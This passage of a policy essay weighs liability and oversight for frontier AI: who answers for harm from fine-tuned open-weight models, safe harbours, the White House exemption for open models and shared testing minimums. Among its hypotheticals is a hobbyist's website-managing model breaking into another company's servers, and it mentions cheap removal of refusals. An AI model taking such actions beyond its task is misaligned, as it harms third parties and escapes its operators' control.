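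Hashim and colleagues write that developers would be liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", but they don't mention open weights or later fine-tuning. The original developer's liability would depend largely on whether a model is still theirs after someone else has changed it, and on whose intentions count. If a criminal fine-tunes a model to attack a hospital and it does, the criminal intended the attack, so the rule might not apply. If a hobbyist fine-tunes the same model to manage a website and it breaks into another company's servers, the case against the original developer is stronger. The final text should settle both questions explicitly.

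If the original developer were liable for every modified version, the cost could easily end open release at the frontier. Suppose people made 10,000 versions of a model, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million in damage. The developer's expected liability would be $100 million, for versions it had never seen. A closed developer, by contrast, could monitor its customers and shut down a dangerous version.

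Supporters of strong liability have good reason to start with the original developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) argues that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because they alone control the design, training data and test results. It also says that these developers routinely pass liability to other businesses by contract. If a developer released a model that was dangerous from the start, it would be unfair to make a small customer pay for the harm.

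Ball's draft statute instead treats anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as the developer of the new version. This would protect the original company from liability for changes it didn't make. But the person who made the change might have no money, so victims could win in court and still receive nothing.

A sensible compromise would divide responsibility according to what each developer could foresee. The original company knows that people will remove refusals, so it should answer for harm that this cheap change makes possible. A downstream developer that adds a new skill, such as controlling laboratory equipment, should answer for the danger that skill creates. The original company could earn legal protection by running a worst-case test before release, like OpenAI's on gpt-oss-120b, and publishing the results. The Manhattan Institute also proposes a safe harbour for open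 weights, which would protect developers from liability if they meet set conditions.

The White House has chosen to exempt American open-weight models from its review, which would cover only the most capable closed models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption avoids discouraging open release, but it leaves out the models that are hardest to correct after release. It also gives companies an incentive to release the weights of a powerful hacking model, since they could avoid review by doing so.

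An exemption based on a model's capabilities would work better. Most open-weight models are well behind the frontier and need no review, while the few that can break into well-defended networks need it regardless of how their developers distribute them. This change would hurt companies such as Nvidia that publish weights and help those that sell only closed models, so both groups' views on it deserve some scepticism.

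### What developers could gain

Oversight could also save developers money. If three authorities each demanded their own 30-day test, a company might have to support 90 days of testing for one model, compared with 30 if all three accepted the same result. States would have to agree to accept the federal tests, because none of the bills introduced or revised in Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

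Clear rules would also help companies plan. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs and her co-sponsors present the SAFE AI Act partly in these terms. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, says it would give companies clear rules and leave room for states to add safeguards. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also set deadlines for the regulator. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists 180-day limits for writing the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing auditors. A developer that knows the requirements six months ahead can build them into its schedule, which OpenAI couldn't do while it waited for the White House framework.

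Rules that apply to everyone can also reduce the pressure to cut testing. Suppose two rivals each plan to spend 30 days testing their next model. One cuts this to 10 days and releases its model 20 days earlier, so the other does the same the next time. Both now test for 10 days, and neither has an advantage. A shared minimum of 30 days would let a company test carefully without losing customers to a faster rival. The regimes in RAND's study were based on a similar belief that market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate safeguards.

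This benefit depends on who has to follow the rules. If a minimum covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, SpaceX and Chinese developers, the first three would still face pressure to finish quickly. They would have a good commercial reason to support a wider rule, even if each would prefer to be exempt.
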